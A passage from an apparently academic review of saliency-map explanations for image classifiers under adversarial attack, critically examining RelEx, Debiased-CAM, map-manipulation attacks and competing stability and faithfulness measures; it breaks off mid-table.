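*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) divides the total positive evidence in a map by the total negative evidence, regardless of location. Rescaling a map by a constant doesn't affect this ratio. On photographs with several objects, three attacks raised it by an average of 0.46 to 0.79 in ViT-B/16. Su and Luo used the change to detect attacks, with scores of 0.76 to 0.84 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. However, measuring the change requires the clean picture, which someone who receives only the attacked one doesn't have. They also didn't test attackers who know about the detector.

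Finally, the same attack could change a map based on a middle layer considerably while leaving one based on an early layer almost the same. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compared the highest-ranked neurons for clean and attacked pictures, layer by layer. The two sets were similar in the first three layers, but in the middle layers 30–40% of the highest-ranked neurons for an attacked picture were not in the clean picture's set. That share fell in the last one or two layers.

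## Maps designed to recover the original object from a fooled network

Boopathy and colleagues trained networks to keep their maps steady under attack. In *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, Lim, Lee and Kim (2021) left the network unchanged and designed a new kind of map. Their method, RelEx, learns a mask of values from 0 to 1 that darkens some pixels and leaves others visible. They count the mask of an attacked picture as a success if the network returns to the original class when given only what the mask leaves visible. For example, if an attack makes the network classify a crow as a teapot, a successful mask makes it classify the masked picture as a crow.

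### How RelEx learns a mask

RelEx learns a separate mask for each picture and class. It first makes 100 copies of the picture and adds random noise to each, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the picture's range of values. Gradient descent then looks for the mask m that minimises

−(1/N) Σᵢ log f_c(m ⊙ xᵢ) + λ₁‖m‖₁ − (λ₂/N) Σᵢ log(1 − f_c((1 − m) ⊙ xᵢ)).

Here x₁ to x_N are the noisy copies, f_c is the network's probability for the chosen class c, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays value by value. The first term is low when the network gives class c a high probability on the masked copies. The same mask has to work on all 100 copies, so it can't depend on the exact values of a few pixels. The second term is proportional to the sum of the mask's values and keeps the mask small.

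The third term is low when the network detects little sign of class c in the part of the image the mask removes. In a picture of two dogs, for example, keeping one dog is enough to preserve the answer "dog", but the other dog would still support that answer in the removed part. The third term therefore pushes the mask to keep both dogs.

Lim and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.0001 and λ₂ to 1. Learning one mask for an ImageNet picture took about 17 seconds on one graphics card, whereas a gradient map needs only one backward pass.

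### The trade-off between stability and accuracy

Lim and colleagues also derive a trade-off between how far a mask remains valid and how accurate it is. Let L(x, m) = −log f_c(m ⊙ x) be the loss on a masked picture, and let τ be the highest loss at which the network still assigns it to class c. Let G be the size of the gradient of log f_c at the masked picture, plus half the amount by which the gradient changes between that picture and its neighbour. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the picture x₀, the masked picture keeps its class up to a distance α that satisfies

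α ≥ (τ − L(x₀, m)) / (‖m‖₁ G).

A smaller mask therefore guarantees a larger distance, as long as the network still recognises the masked picture by a clear margin. This fits the intuition that only a few features survive a large perturbation.

The other half of the trade-off is less well supported. Lim and colleagues derive the bound L(x₀ + γ, m) ≤ α‖m‖₁G for a neighbour at distance α, where γ is the change to the picture, and conclude that accuracy across the neighbours grows with the size of the mask. But a larger mask raises this upper limit on the loss, which weakens the guarantee of accuracy. The bound also omits the loss on the original masked picture, which was part of their starting approximation. Without that term, a mask of zeros would have a loss of at most zero for every class, so a black picture would count as perfect evidence for all of them.

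Putting the missing term back gives

L(x₀ + γ, m) ≤ L(x₀, m) + α‖m‖₁G,

and this version does contain a trade-off. Shrinking the mask tends to reduce the second term, but once the mask removes too much of the object, the first term rises. The objective balances the same two things, so the error in the derivation doesn't undermine the method itself.

### Retrieving the original class

Lim and colleagues used PGD to attack 4,000 ImageNet pictures on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1,000 Restricted ImageNet pictures on an adversarially trained version. The limit on the change to each pixel value ranged from 0.07 to 8. The network's inputs run from −2.117 to 2.639, so 0.07 is about 1.5% of the range and 8 is more than the whole range.

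For each attacked picture, they multiplied the picture by its saliency map and recorded whether the network's top answer for the result was the original class. On the ordinary network, RelEx recovered the original class at every perturbation size, while the other methods did much worse even at a size of 0.07. The table shows the probability of the original class for one example picture.

| What the network sees | Clean picture | Attack, 0.07 | Attack, 1 |
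|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.997 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| Masked by RelEx | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Masked by Grad-CAM | 0.996 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.176 |
| Masked by SmoothGrad | 0.828 | 0.351 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Masked by Integrated Gradients | 0.018 | 0.018 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a picture. The Integrated Gradients map failed on the clean picture too, which suggests that it makes a poor mask. Its values weren't meant to set brightness, so multiplying a picture by them can leave something the network can't recognise. Low retrieval rates for such methods are therefore weak evidence that an attack has spoiled their maps.

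Grad-CAM's map worked as a mask on the clean picture but failed after the attack. Locating the object, as Grad-CAM did in the airliner test, may not be enough to recover its class, because the region the mask leaves visible still contains part of the perturbation.

Lim and colleagues also measured how similar the pixel rankings were between the maps of clean and attacked pictures. RelEx's maps were about as similar as those of the other methods, and without the noisy copies they were less similar than any of the others. RelEx's masks change with the perturbation, usually becoming sparser as it grows, so RelEx does not retrieve the original class by keeping its map unchanged.

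The larger perturbations are also a weaker test than they appear. Lim and colleagues ran 40 attack steps of 0.01 each, which can move a pixel value by at most 0.4. But at a limit of 1, the average Euclidean distance between clean and attacked pictures was 215, or about 0.55 per value for a 224 by 224 picture. The attack presumably started from a random point within the limit, so much of the larger perturbations would be random noise. RelEx learns its masks on copies with similar amounts of random noise, which gives it an advantage.

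### The relevance scores

A second test measures the relevance of a map's highest-ranked pixels. Deletion removes pixels in order from highest-ranked to lowest and measures the area D under the curve of the class's probability, where lower is better. Preservation removes them in the reverse order and measures the corresponding area P, where higher is better. The relevance score R is the harmonic mean of P and 1 − D.

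| Network and method | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, RelEx | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary, other methods | 0.03–0.18 | 0.03–0.17 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Adversarially trained, RelEx | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Adversarially trained, other methods | 0.35–0.58 | 0.30–0.45 | 0.13–0.39 | 0.07–0.16 |

RelEx scores far higher than the other methods on the ordinary network, but this test is not independent of the retrieval test. Lim and colleagues appear to start removing pixels from the masked picture rather than the whole one. If the network gives the original class a probability near zero on a method's masked picture, that method's preservation score (P) will also be near zero. With a P of 0.05, even a perfect deletion score gives an R of about 0.10.

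Their results for clean ImageNet pictures are quite different. RelEx had the best deletion score, 0.0567 against 0.1232 for Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM had the better preservation score, 0.5647 against 0.4093. Combining the two scores by the same formula gives about 0.69 for Grad-CAM and 0.57 for RelEx. Lim and colleagues nevertheless claim that RelEx performs best on both measures. It would be odd for a method to find relevant pixels much better on attacked pictures than on clean ones, so the two sets of scores may come from different procedures.

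### Which class the mask explains

Lim and colleagues do not explicitly state which class they gave RelEx for an attacked picture, but it was almost certainly the original class. Their notation always refers to the class of the clean picture, and their theory assumes that masked neighbours of that picture keep its class. The results also support this reading. In a test on CIFAR-10, RelEx made the network confident of whatever class they chose. If they had chosen the attack class, the network would have assigned the masked pictures to that class, and the retrieval rate would have been close to zero.

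RelEx recovers the original class partly because it optimises nearly the same thing that the test measures. It adjusts the mask until the network gives the original class a high probability, and the test then checks whether that class has the highest probability. Most of the rival methods do not optimise this quantity. The optimisation could still have failed. RT-Sal, an earlier method that also learns masks and penalises their size, had a relevance score of only 0.12 at the smallest perturbation.

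RelEx is also limited in practice because it needs to be told the original class. Someone who receives only an attacked picture doesn't know which class to ask about. If they did, they would already have found the network's mistake.

A different version of the test avoids most of this circularity. Lim and colleagues learned a mask from the clean picture and applied it to the attacked one. These masks still recovered the original class for perturbations up to 1, which is better evidence that a RelEx mask picks out something that survives the attack.

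The paper doesn't show whether the visible pixels still contained evidence for the object or whether the mask merely removed most of the perturbation. PGD changes pixels all over the picture, so hiding a large part of it also hides a large part of the attack. A random mask of the same size would have helped separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

### High-scoring masks for all ten classes

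The CIFAR-10 test used 400 pictures of class 8, "ship" in the standard numbering. Lim and colleagues learned a mask for each of the ten classes, on both the clean pictures and versions attacked with a limit of 8/255. A ResNet-18 gave the chosen class a probability close to 1 every time. They also learned masks for "automobile", "dog" and "truck" on pictures of class 7, "horse". The network again gave the chosen class a high probability and the other classes almost none.

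They conclude that RelEx can extract an explanation for any class as long as the input contains relevant evidence. So when a network is under attack, a mask that makes it answer "ship" doesn't show that it had chosen "ship", or even come close, because an equally successful mask exists for "frog".

The attacked input from the earlier two-feature example, (0.5, 1.7), shows how this can happen. Masking a feature removes its contribution to both scores.

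| Mask | What remains | Score for A | Score for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.7) | 3.2 | 3.9 | B |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1.7) | 1.7 | 3.4 | B |

The mask (1, 0) retrieves the original class A, and the part it removes gives B. The mask (0, 1) does the reverse. Each scores well on the objective for its own class. The mask for A correctly shows that the first feature favours A, but the network classified the full input, with both features, as B.

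A mask may also create evidence that the picture did not contain. RelEx uses gradients to adjust many values until a chosen class wins, which is also how many adversarial attacks work. The noisy copies offer some protection, because a mask that relied on exact pixel values would fail on most of them. They don't protect against a mask whose outline looks like part of a truck to the network, since that outline is the same in every copy. Learning masks for plain grey pictures or pure noise would test for this. If those masks also produced probabilities near 1, the success on absent classes would reveal little about the original pictures.

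The results from the adversarially trained network are consistent with this worry. Small patterns mislead such a network less easily, and RelEx's relevance score was lower on it, falling from 0.78 to 0.56 as the perturbation grew. However, a successful attack on this network may also have to damage more of the real evidence for the object, which would lower the score for a different reason.

### Explaining a neighbourhood of pictures

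Lim and colleagues can reply that they never set out to explain only the network's answer to one picture. They define a reliable explanation as one that identifies the features relevant to the input and to the data points around it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already warned that a saliency map is only a local explanation and may look very different after a single pixel changes. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added that one map may be too brittle to support real understanding, and suggested examining how the model behaves in a neighbourhood of the input.

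Suppose a network answers "teapot" for an attacked picture of a crow but "crow" for 90 of 100 noisy copies of it. A map for "crow" then describes how the network treats most of the noisy copies. That may be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the network to recognise crows than knowing why one carefully chosen set of pixel values produced "teapot".

This reply works only if the network classifies the noisy copies as "crow" again. If it still classified 90 of them as "teapot", an explanation of the neighbourhood would have to be mainly about "teapot". RelEx can't distinguish these cases because it is given the class to explain. Lim and colleagues don't report how the network classified the unmasked copies. A user could classify the copies first and then explain the most common answer. If that answer were "crow", the user would also have learned which class to ask about.

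RelEx's advantage probably comes mostly from optimising the mask for a chosen class. SmoothGrad also uses noisy copies of the image, but its relevance score was only 0.18 at the smallest perturbation, so noisy copies alone are not enough for a map to recover the original class.

A neighbourhood explanation can also fail on the picture it is meant to explain. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) defines a local explanation as a rule that predicts the model's response near a given point. In the crow example, the rule "the network outputs 'crow' here" would be right for 90 of the copies and wrong for the attacked picture at their centre. The rule summarises the region well but doesn't explain why the network labelled this picture "teapot".

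### Debiased-CAM, which retrains the network

Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, studied blur, shifts in colour and changes from day to night. These distortions are plain to see and can occur without anyone trying to fool the network. In one blurred picture, the Grad-CAM map for "fish" marked a man instead of the fish. Zhang and colleagues wanted the map to match the one for the clean picture.

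Their method works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on clean pictures and compute its Grad-CAM map for each picture's correct class.
2. Distort the pictures.
3. Train a second network to classify the distorted pictures while matching the maps from the first step.

The training loss is L_y + ω_M L_M, where L_y is the classification loss, L_M is the mean squared difference between the two maps, and ω_M is the weight on L_M. One version of the network also learns to estimate how strong the distortion is, so it can handle pictures with an unknown amount of blur.

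Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it correlates with the ordinary network's map of the clean picture. This differs from being faithful to what a network does with the picture it is given. They grant that the ordinary network's misplaced maps "truly reflect the model reasoning", but object that such maps conflict with users' expectations and can harm trust.

Yet the restored maps may be faithful in the stricter sense too, because they explain a different network. If the second network has learned to find the fish in the blur, a map on the fish describes it correctly. Its accuracy supports this interpretation, since learning only to produce nicer maps would not be expected to improve classification. On blurred pictures from ten ImageNet classes, training on the maps improved classification by up to 2.33 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning on blurred pictures did.

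Debiased-CAM can correct the answer as well as the map, whereas RelEx gives a fooled network a map of the original object and leaves the network fooled. When Debiased-CAM corrects both, the map can follow the object and the decision at once. The two conflict again if the second network still gets the answer wrong. Its training matches maps only for the correct class, so it isn't taught what the map for a wrong answer should look like.

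Zhang and colleagues did not test adversarial examples. They expect maps to deviate more under attack than under blur, because an attacker can choose the noise, and they think training against attacks may be harder. Yu and colleagues later trained CLIP to reproduce clean maps, and their work suggests that this general approach can help against attacks. Zhang and colleagues also warn that someone could use similar training to make an unfair model look fair, by teaching it to produce acceptable explanations.

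### What users made of the restored maps

Zhang and colleagues ran two user studies with ten pictures at three levels of blur. Participants saw an ordinary network's map of the clean picture, its map of the blurred picture, or the restored map from the retrained network.

In the first study, 32 people marked the important parts of each unblurred picture on a grid of 25 cells and then rated all three maps. On blurred pictures, the ordinary maps agreed with people's markings 21% to 44% as well as the clean maps did, while the restored maps agreed 69% to 79% as well. The average ratings, out of 10, were 7.83 for the clean maps, 6.00 to 7.21 for the restored maps and 3.05 to 4.98 for the ordinary maps of blurred pictures. The restored maps clearly did better than the ordinary maps of blurred pictures on both of these measures of plausibility.

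The second study tested whether the maps helped people check a label. Its 155 participants saw a blurred picture with one map and estimated how likely each of ten labels was.

| Measure, weak blur | Ordinary map of blurred picture | Restored map |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 18.2% | 9.5% |
| Confidence in the correct label | 75.4% | 82.8% |
| Perceived helpfulness (−3 to 3) | 0.15 | 1.56 |

Under strong blur, people still found the restored maps more helpful, but they did not label the pictures any better.

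The evidence for better labelling is weaker than the halved error rate suggests. Zhang and colleagues made many comparisons, so they counted only results with p below 0.001 as significant. The overall effect of map type on correct labelling had a p-value of 0.043, which is above that threshold. The p-values for perceived truthfulness and helpfulness were well below it.

The choice of pictures also favoured the restored maps. Zhang and colleagues selected pictures whose clean maps fitted the label well and whose maps under strong blur were visibly wrong. They always showed the map for the correct label, even when the network had misclassified the blurred picture. The studies therefore show that a map highlighting the object can help people recognise it, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether such a map helps people notice or understand a network's wrong answer. Some participants trusted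 the map blindly when the blur left them little other information, so a convincing map next to a wrong label might have misled them.

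## Stability tests that do or do not allow for a changed output

Most attacks in earlier sections aimed to change the network's answer, but demands for stable maps grew out of attacks that change the map and leave the answer alone. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imagined a doctor whose software classifies a tissue image as malignant and highlights one region. If the software also classified an almost identical image as malignant but highlighted a different region, the doctor would not know where to take a biopsy.

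### Changing the map without changing the answer

Ghorbani and colleagues tried to change the saliency maps of 512 ImageNet pictures that a network had classified correctly. Their attack takes 300 small steps, each in a direction that changes the map, and keeps only altered pictures with the original label. In one example, it moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, but the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. Even random noise had a large effect. When the researchers raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 at random, the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

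The same top class can hide a large change in the logits, so one could still suspect that the network's output had changed. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, ruled this out by keeping the whole output nearly constant. They chose a target map in advance and looked for an altered picture x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

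Here h is the map, hᵗ the target map, g the network's output for all classes, and γ the weight on keeping that output the same. The attack was tested on VGG-16, with 100 pictures for each of six saliency methods. The altered maps closely matched their targets, so that a picture of a dog, for example, produced the map of a cat, while the median change in the output was about 0.001.

Guided backpropagation, one of the six methods, had produced nearly the same map of the panda after an attack changed the network's answer. In this test, its maps changed even though the answer stayed the same. A method can therefore be stable under attacks that change the answer but unstable under attacks that target the map.

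### Why the map can move

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically for the gradient map. All the inputs with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient without changing the score. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where the gradient's direction changes abruptly.

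A made-up network shows the effect. Its score for one class is the larger of two features, and a rival class always scores 0.5.

| | Input (1, 0.99) | Input (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |

The inputs are almost the same and the scores are identical, but the gradient map moves entirely from one feature to the other. Both gradient maps are correct, because at each input a very small change to the lower feature has no effect. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say of their own results that the map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and they attribute the fragility to the network.

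SmoothGrad's maps are much steadier because they average out the abrupt gradient changes that occur where a ReLU switches on or off, but they describe the input's neighbourhood better than the exact input. Dombrowski and colleagues instead smoothed the network, replacing each ReLU with a rounded version when computing the map. This recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures. They proved that the two kinds of smoothing are nearly equivalent for a network with one layer.

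These attacks give a good reason to want stable maps when the network's output stays the same, but no reason to keep the same map once the network labels a crow a "teapot".

### Stability relative to the network's behaviour

Most stability measures follow the principle, from *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, that similar inputs should have similar explanations. A common version divides the distance between two maps by the distance between their inputs and takes the largest ratio near the original image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) instead averages the distance between maps over the whole neighbourhood, whatever the network outputs there. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also scores maps by how much they change under small noise, but explicitly excludes adversarial noise.

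Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected that earlier stability measures assume a network behaves similarly on similar inputs. They trained a small network on points arranged in circles and found neighbouring points that it put in the same class but represented very differently internally. They argued that explanations should vary where the network's behaviour differs.

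Their relative stability measures therefore compare the relative change in the map with one of three other changes:

- the relative change in the input
- the relative change in an internal layer
- the change in the logits.

Each measure is the largest ratio among nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and a lower value means a more stable map. If the denominator is close to zero, a small constant replaces it.

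The choice of denominator can reverse a stability test's result. Suppose the made-up network above adds two hidden units to get the larger feature. The first unit is the amount by which the first feature exceeds the second, and the second unit is the second feature. Between the two inputs, the first unit falls from 0.01 to 0, a relative change of 100%. The SmoothGrad map has a relative change of about 16%, measured by Euclidean length.

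| Comparison | Change in the denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.014 | about 11 |
| Internal layer | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Logits | 0 | 0.16 divided by the small constant |

The map looks unstable relative to the input and very unstable relative to the output, but quite stable relative to the hidden layer. A user who cares only about the score will prefer the test relative to the output, while one who wants to know how the network arrived at the score has a reason to accept the change in the map.

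Agarwal and colleagues tested seven kinds of explanation, including random importance scores as a control, on data about credit, bail and income. For each data set, they took 100 test points and made 50 perturbed copies of each. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad was the most stable on average, by 12.7%.

The measures penalise a map only for changing too much. A map that is the same for every input gets a ratio of zero, the best possible value, even if the network's internal behaviour changes completely. The measures therefore don't test Agarwal and colleagues' requirement that explanations should vary with behaviour. Boopathy and colleagues' two-class bound does set a minimum change for complete maps when the decision flips. The relative measures exclude that case because they require the same predicted class. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026)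 still lists all three versions among the established measures.

### Is the method unstable, or the network?

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *Rethinking Robustness*. If a network reacts strongly to tiny changes, an accurate map will change too, and the saliency method will do poorly on an ordinary stability test because of the network's weakness. They want a test whose result does not depend on how well the network was trained.

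They call an input x̃ similar to x if it satisfies two conditions:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ.

Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR) is the average Euclidean distance between the saliency map of an input x and the maps of similar inputs. Similar inputs are close to x both in their pixel values and in F_y, the logit of the class y that the network predicts for x. A lower OSR means the map is more stable.

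Random noise is a poor source of similar inputs because it can change the classification. In one example, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value made the network misclassify about half the copies, and noise of 0.06 raised this to 85%. A generative adversarial network was used instead, in which one network learns to produce pictures that another can't tell from real ones. The real pictures were about 1,500 copies of a single image. Additional terms in the training loss controlled the logit and favored pictures that the classifier assigned to the original class. Each image needed its own generator, which took about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

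To test the measure, Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad classifier on each of three data sets. The bad ones had only one or two passes through the training data.

| Classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 99.1% | 83.9% | 94.5% |
| Badly trained | 69.02% | 56.9% | 76.5% |

OSR ranked the saliency methods in the same order for the good and the bad classifier. An older measure, which compares a picture's map with the maps of nearby training pictures in the same predicted class, ranked them differently for the two classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good classifier and fourth for the bad one.

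Kiourti and colleagues wanted a constant ranking, but it has another possible explanation. OSR uses the raw distance between maps without adjusting for their size, so if one method's values are ten times smaller than another's, its distances will be ten times smaller too. The ranking might therefore partly reflect the scale of each method's values, which could stay much the same from one classifier to the next. Agarwal and colleagues used relative changes to avoid this problem.

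Euclidean distance can also fail to reflect differences a viewer would notice. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared an image's map with two altered versions. The closer version shared only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the more distant one shared 92%.

### The most stable maps were not the most faithful

SmoothGrad was the second most stable method by OSR but had the lowest fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues measured fidelity by replacing random sets of pixels with neutral values and correlating the drop in the network's output with the total importance of those pixels in the map. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient were less stable but had higher fidelity. The researchers ask whether stability trades off against fidelity.

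Part of this result may come from the fidelity test. In the earlier two-feature example, class A's gradient on the changed input is (3, 1), but setting the features to zero lowers its score by 1.5 and 1.7, exactly the values in the contribution map. The test therefore favours methods that measure contributions over those that, like SmoothGrad, measure sensitivity. This can't be the whole explanation, because SmoothGrad also scored below the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity too. Averaging over a neighbourhood may well have lost information about the individual picture.

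### What closeness in one logit leaves out

Kiourti and colleagues generated their pictures with δ set to 5, a loose limit. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides the odds of that class by about 148. They chose a large value to include as many pictures as possible that keep the original class. The generated pictures look like the original, but they are not always numerically close to it because the generator has no explicit limit on pixel distance.

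The printed training loss also conflicts with the definition, which calls for the logit to fall by at most δ. The loss penalises pictures whose logit has fallen by less than δ, so it pushes the logit down by at least δ. The formula may be a misprint, since the researchers' plots show differences within the limit.

More important for attacked pictures, the definition constrains only one logit. In the invented network from the airliner example, the attack raised the airliner logit but did not change the boxer logit. So if the pixel change is small enough, the two pictures count as similar under the printed definition, even though the network's decision has changed.

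In practice, Kiourti and colleagues also require similar inputs to have the same predicted class. This excludes the attacked picture, so their measure does not address whether its map should change. Even when the prediction stays the same, another class's logit can rise almost to the level of the predicted class's. A contrast map should show this, but OSR would count the change in the map as instability.

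Some papers also use "stability" in an unrelated sense. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is stable if adding a few more features rarely changes the prediction. This is closer to RelEx's test, where the visible part of a picture must be enough for the network to predict a chosen class, than to a comparison of two maps.

### Vision transformers that count stability as faithfulness

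In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat stability as part of faithfulness. They argue that noise can easily distort an unstable explanation, which makes it unreliable for diagnosing a model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the weaker claim that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones.

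Hu and colleagues call a vision transformer faithful if two conditions hold for every picture x′ within a distance R of the original picture x:

1. The k image patches with the most attention largely stay the same. At least a share β of them must appear in both lists.
2. The probabilities that the network gives to the classes stay close, within a limit γ.

The second condition is necessary because a ranking doesn't show how large the attention values are. The attention vectors (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2) rank four patches in the same order but could lead to different answers. If γ is small enough, the top class can't change anywhere within R. The definition thus avoids the conflict over attacked pictures by requiring that no attack within R succeeds.

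It does not test faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A network that attended to the same patches and gave the same answer for every picture would meet both conditions, even if its answer did not depend on those patches.

To make an existing transformer meet the conditions, Hu and colleagues process each picture before the network sees it:

1. Add Gaussian noise, which drowns out much of a small, precisely chosen perturbation.
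2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy pictures.
3. Give the cleaned picture to the transformer. Repeating the process and combining the results makes them steadier.

They tested this against PGD with a limit of 8/255, mainly by comparing maps with outlines of the objects. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the ImageNet experiments. The table shows both sets of results for one transformer, ViT, and one saliency method, Transformer Attribution, which combines gradients with relevance scores.

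| Agreement with object outlines, under attack | Hu, ordinary | Hu, cleaned | Kurek, ordinary | Kurek, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Mean intersection over union | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Mean average precision | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and they are in plausibility, not faithfulness. Hu and colleagues also tested the network itself by erasing pixels in order of importance. With cleaning, accuracy fell more than without it when they erased important pixels first, and less when they erased unimportant ones. Kurek and colleagues found the same general trends on 4,000 pictures.

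### What the reproduction questioned

Cleaning did not help every combination of network and saliency method. On DeiT, another transformer, pixel accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.79 for Transformer Attribution but fell from 0.66 to 0.60 for raw attention. Several of the ordinary methods also scored much lower than in the original paper. Kurek and colleagues had only an outdated version of the code, and the original team did not send them the newer one.

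They examined two theorems and could not verify either as stated. The first gives a limit on γ that guarantees an unchanged prediction. It fails in a special case, which they fixed by requiring γ to be strictly below the limit. The second says how much noise makes a transformer faithful. They could not follow part of its proof and substituted a result from earlier work. As printed, their version sets a maximum for the noise instead of a minimum. This is probably a slip, because more noise makes the processed versions of two neighbouring pictures more alike.

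Kurek and colleagues also object to the name and "would rather call it a robust ViT", since the definition is almost entirely about robustness. They dispute the claim that the method is efficient because they found that it increased running time and carbon emissions more than tenfold in some cases.

It is unclear how often cleaning restores the correct answer. Hu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.85 under attack with cleaning, but their figures for the ordinary transformer range from 0.78 to 0.82 depending on the saliency method. Drawing a saliency map does not normally change a network's answer, so it is hard to tell what these numbers measure. Kurek and colleagues left them out because Hu and colleagues never define them.

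Those who want the map to follow the network's decision and those who want it to follow the object can agree when cleaning restores the correct answer, as they can when Debiased-CAM corrects a label, but they still disagree when cleaning fails to restore it.

### Explanations that offer recourse

A mathematical result also limits how much stability we can demand of explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies explanations for people who want to change a model's decision about them, such as a rejected loan application. An explanation provides recourse if it points in a direction that would bring enough improvement within the distance the person can move. If no such direction exists, any explanation is allowed. An explanation method is robust if it is continuous, meaning that the explanation does not jump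 when the input changes slightly.

Their theorem has these conditions:

- The person can move some positive distance δ.
- The benefit of a move depends only on the model's outputs before and after.
- For some pair of outputs, moving from one to the other is a sufficient improvement, while staying at the first is not.
- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than δ along which the person may move.

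In that case, for at least one continuous model, no method of assigning importance to features can be continuous and also offer recourse wherever recourse exists.

The function f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose someone wants to raise f by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Moving right works if x ≥ −0.75, and moving left works if x ≤ 0.75. The explanation must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. A continuous explanation has to pass through zero in between, where it gives no direction even though either direction would work. SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is continuous and fails at x = 0.

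Fokkema and colleagues show the same failure with saliency maps. In their example, an automatic check accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. When the two are equally bright, making the background either lighter or darker would help, but the gradient map is blank. They suggest giving people a set of possible directions instead of one, and would choose recourse over robustness if they could not have both.

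The theorem does not apply to every model. If the acceptable inputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the shortest path into the set gives an explanation with both properties. A two-class linear classifier meets this condition.

In the earlier two-feature example, suppose someone wants the answer A, and the explanation is the shortest change to the input needed to reach it. On the clean input (1, 1), the answer is already A, so the shortest change is (0, 0). On the attacked input (0.5, 1.7), it is (0.28, −0.14), which brings both scores to 3.9. This explanation changes continuously with the input, yet it reflects the changed decision. A map can therefore be robust in Fokkema and colleagues' sense and still follow the network's answer.

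The result has limited relevance to the dispute over attacked pictures. It applies to maps that someone reads as directions for changing the input, such as a map of what would turn "teapot" back into "crow", but not to maps that only locate the crow or divide a logit among the pixels. The conflict in the theorem also doesn't depend on an attack or a changed decision, since it arises for x² between neighbouring inputs with almost the same output. And a continuous map may still change very steeply, so a map that is robust in the theorem's sense could fail any of the numerical stability tests above.

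## How an evaluator can choose what the map should do

Tests of stability can disagree because they compare the change in a map with different things. Measures of faithfulness disagree for a similar reason. Shanklin and colleagues trace their conflicts to three choices that the definition of faithfulness leaves open:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
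- how to combine the results of many comparisons.

They rewrote eight existing measures in these terms. Some measures test whether an explanation's values predict changes in the model's score. Others test whether removing the highlighted features lowers the score, or whether those features alone keep it high.

### Three measures with three different winners

In one of their examples, a model has four features, each present or absent, and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table gives ratings for three explanations of this score.

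| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
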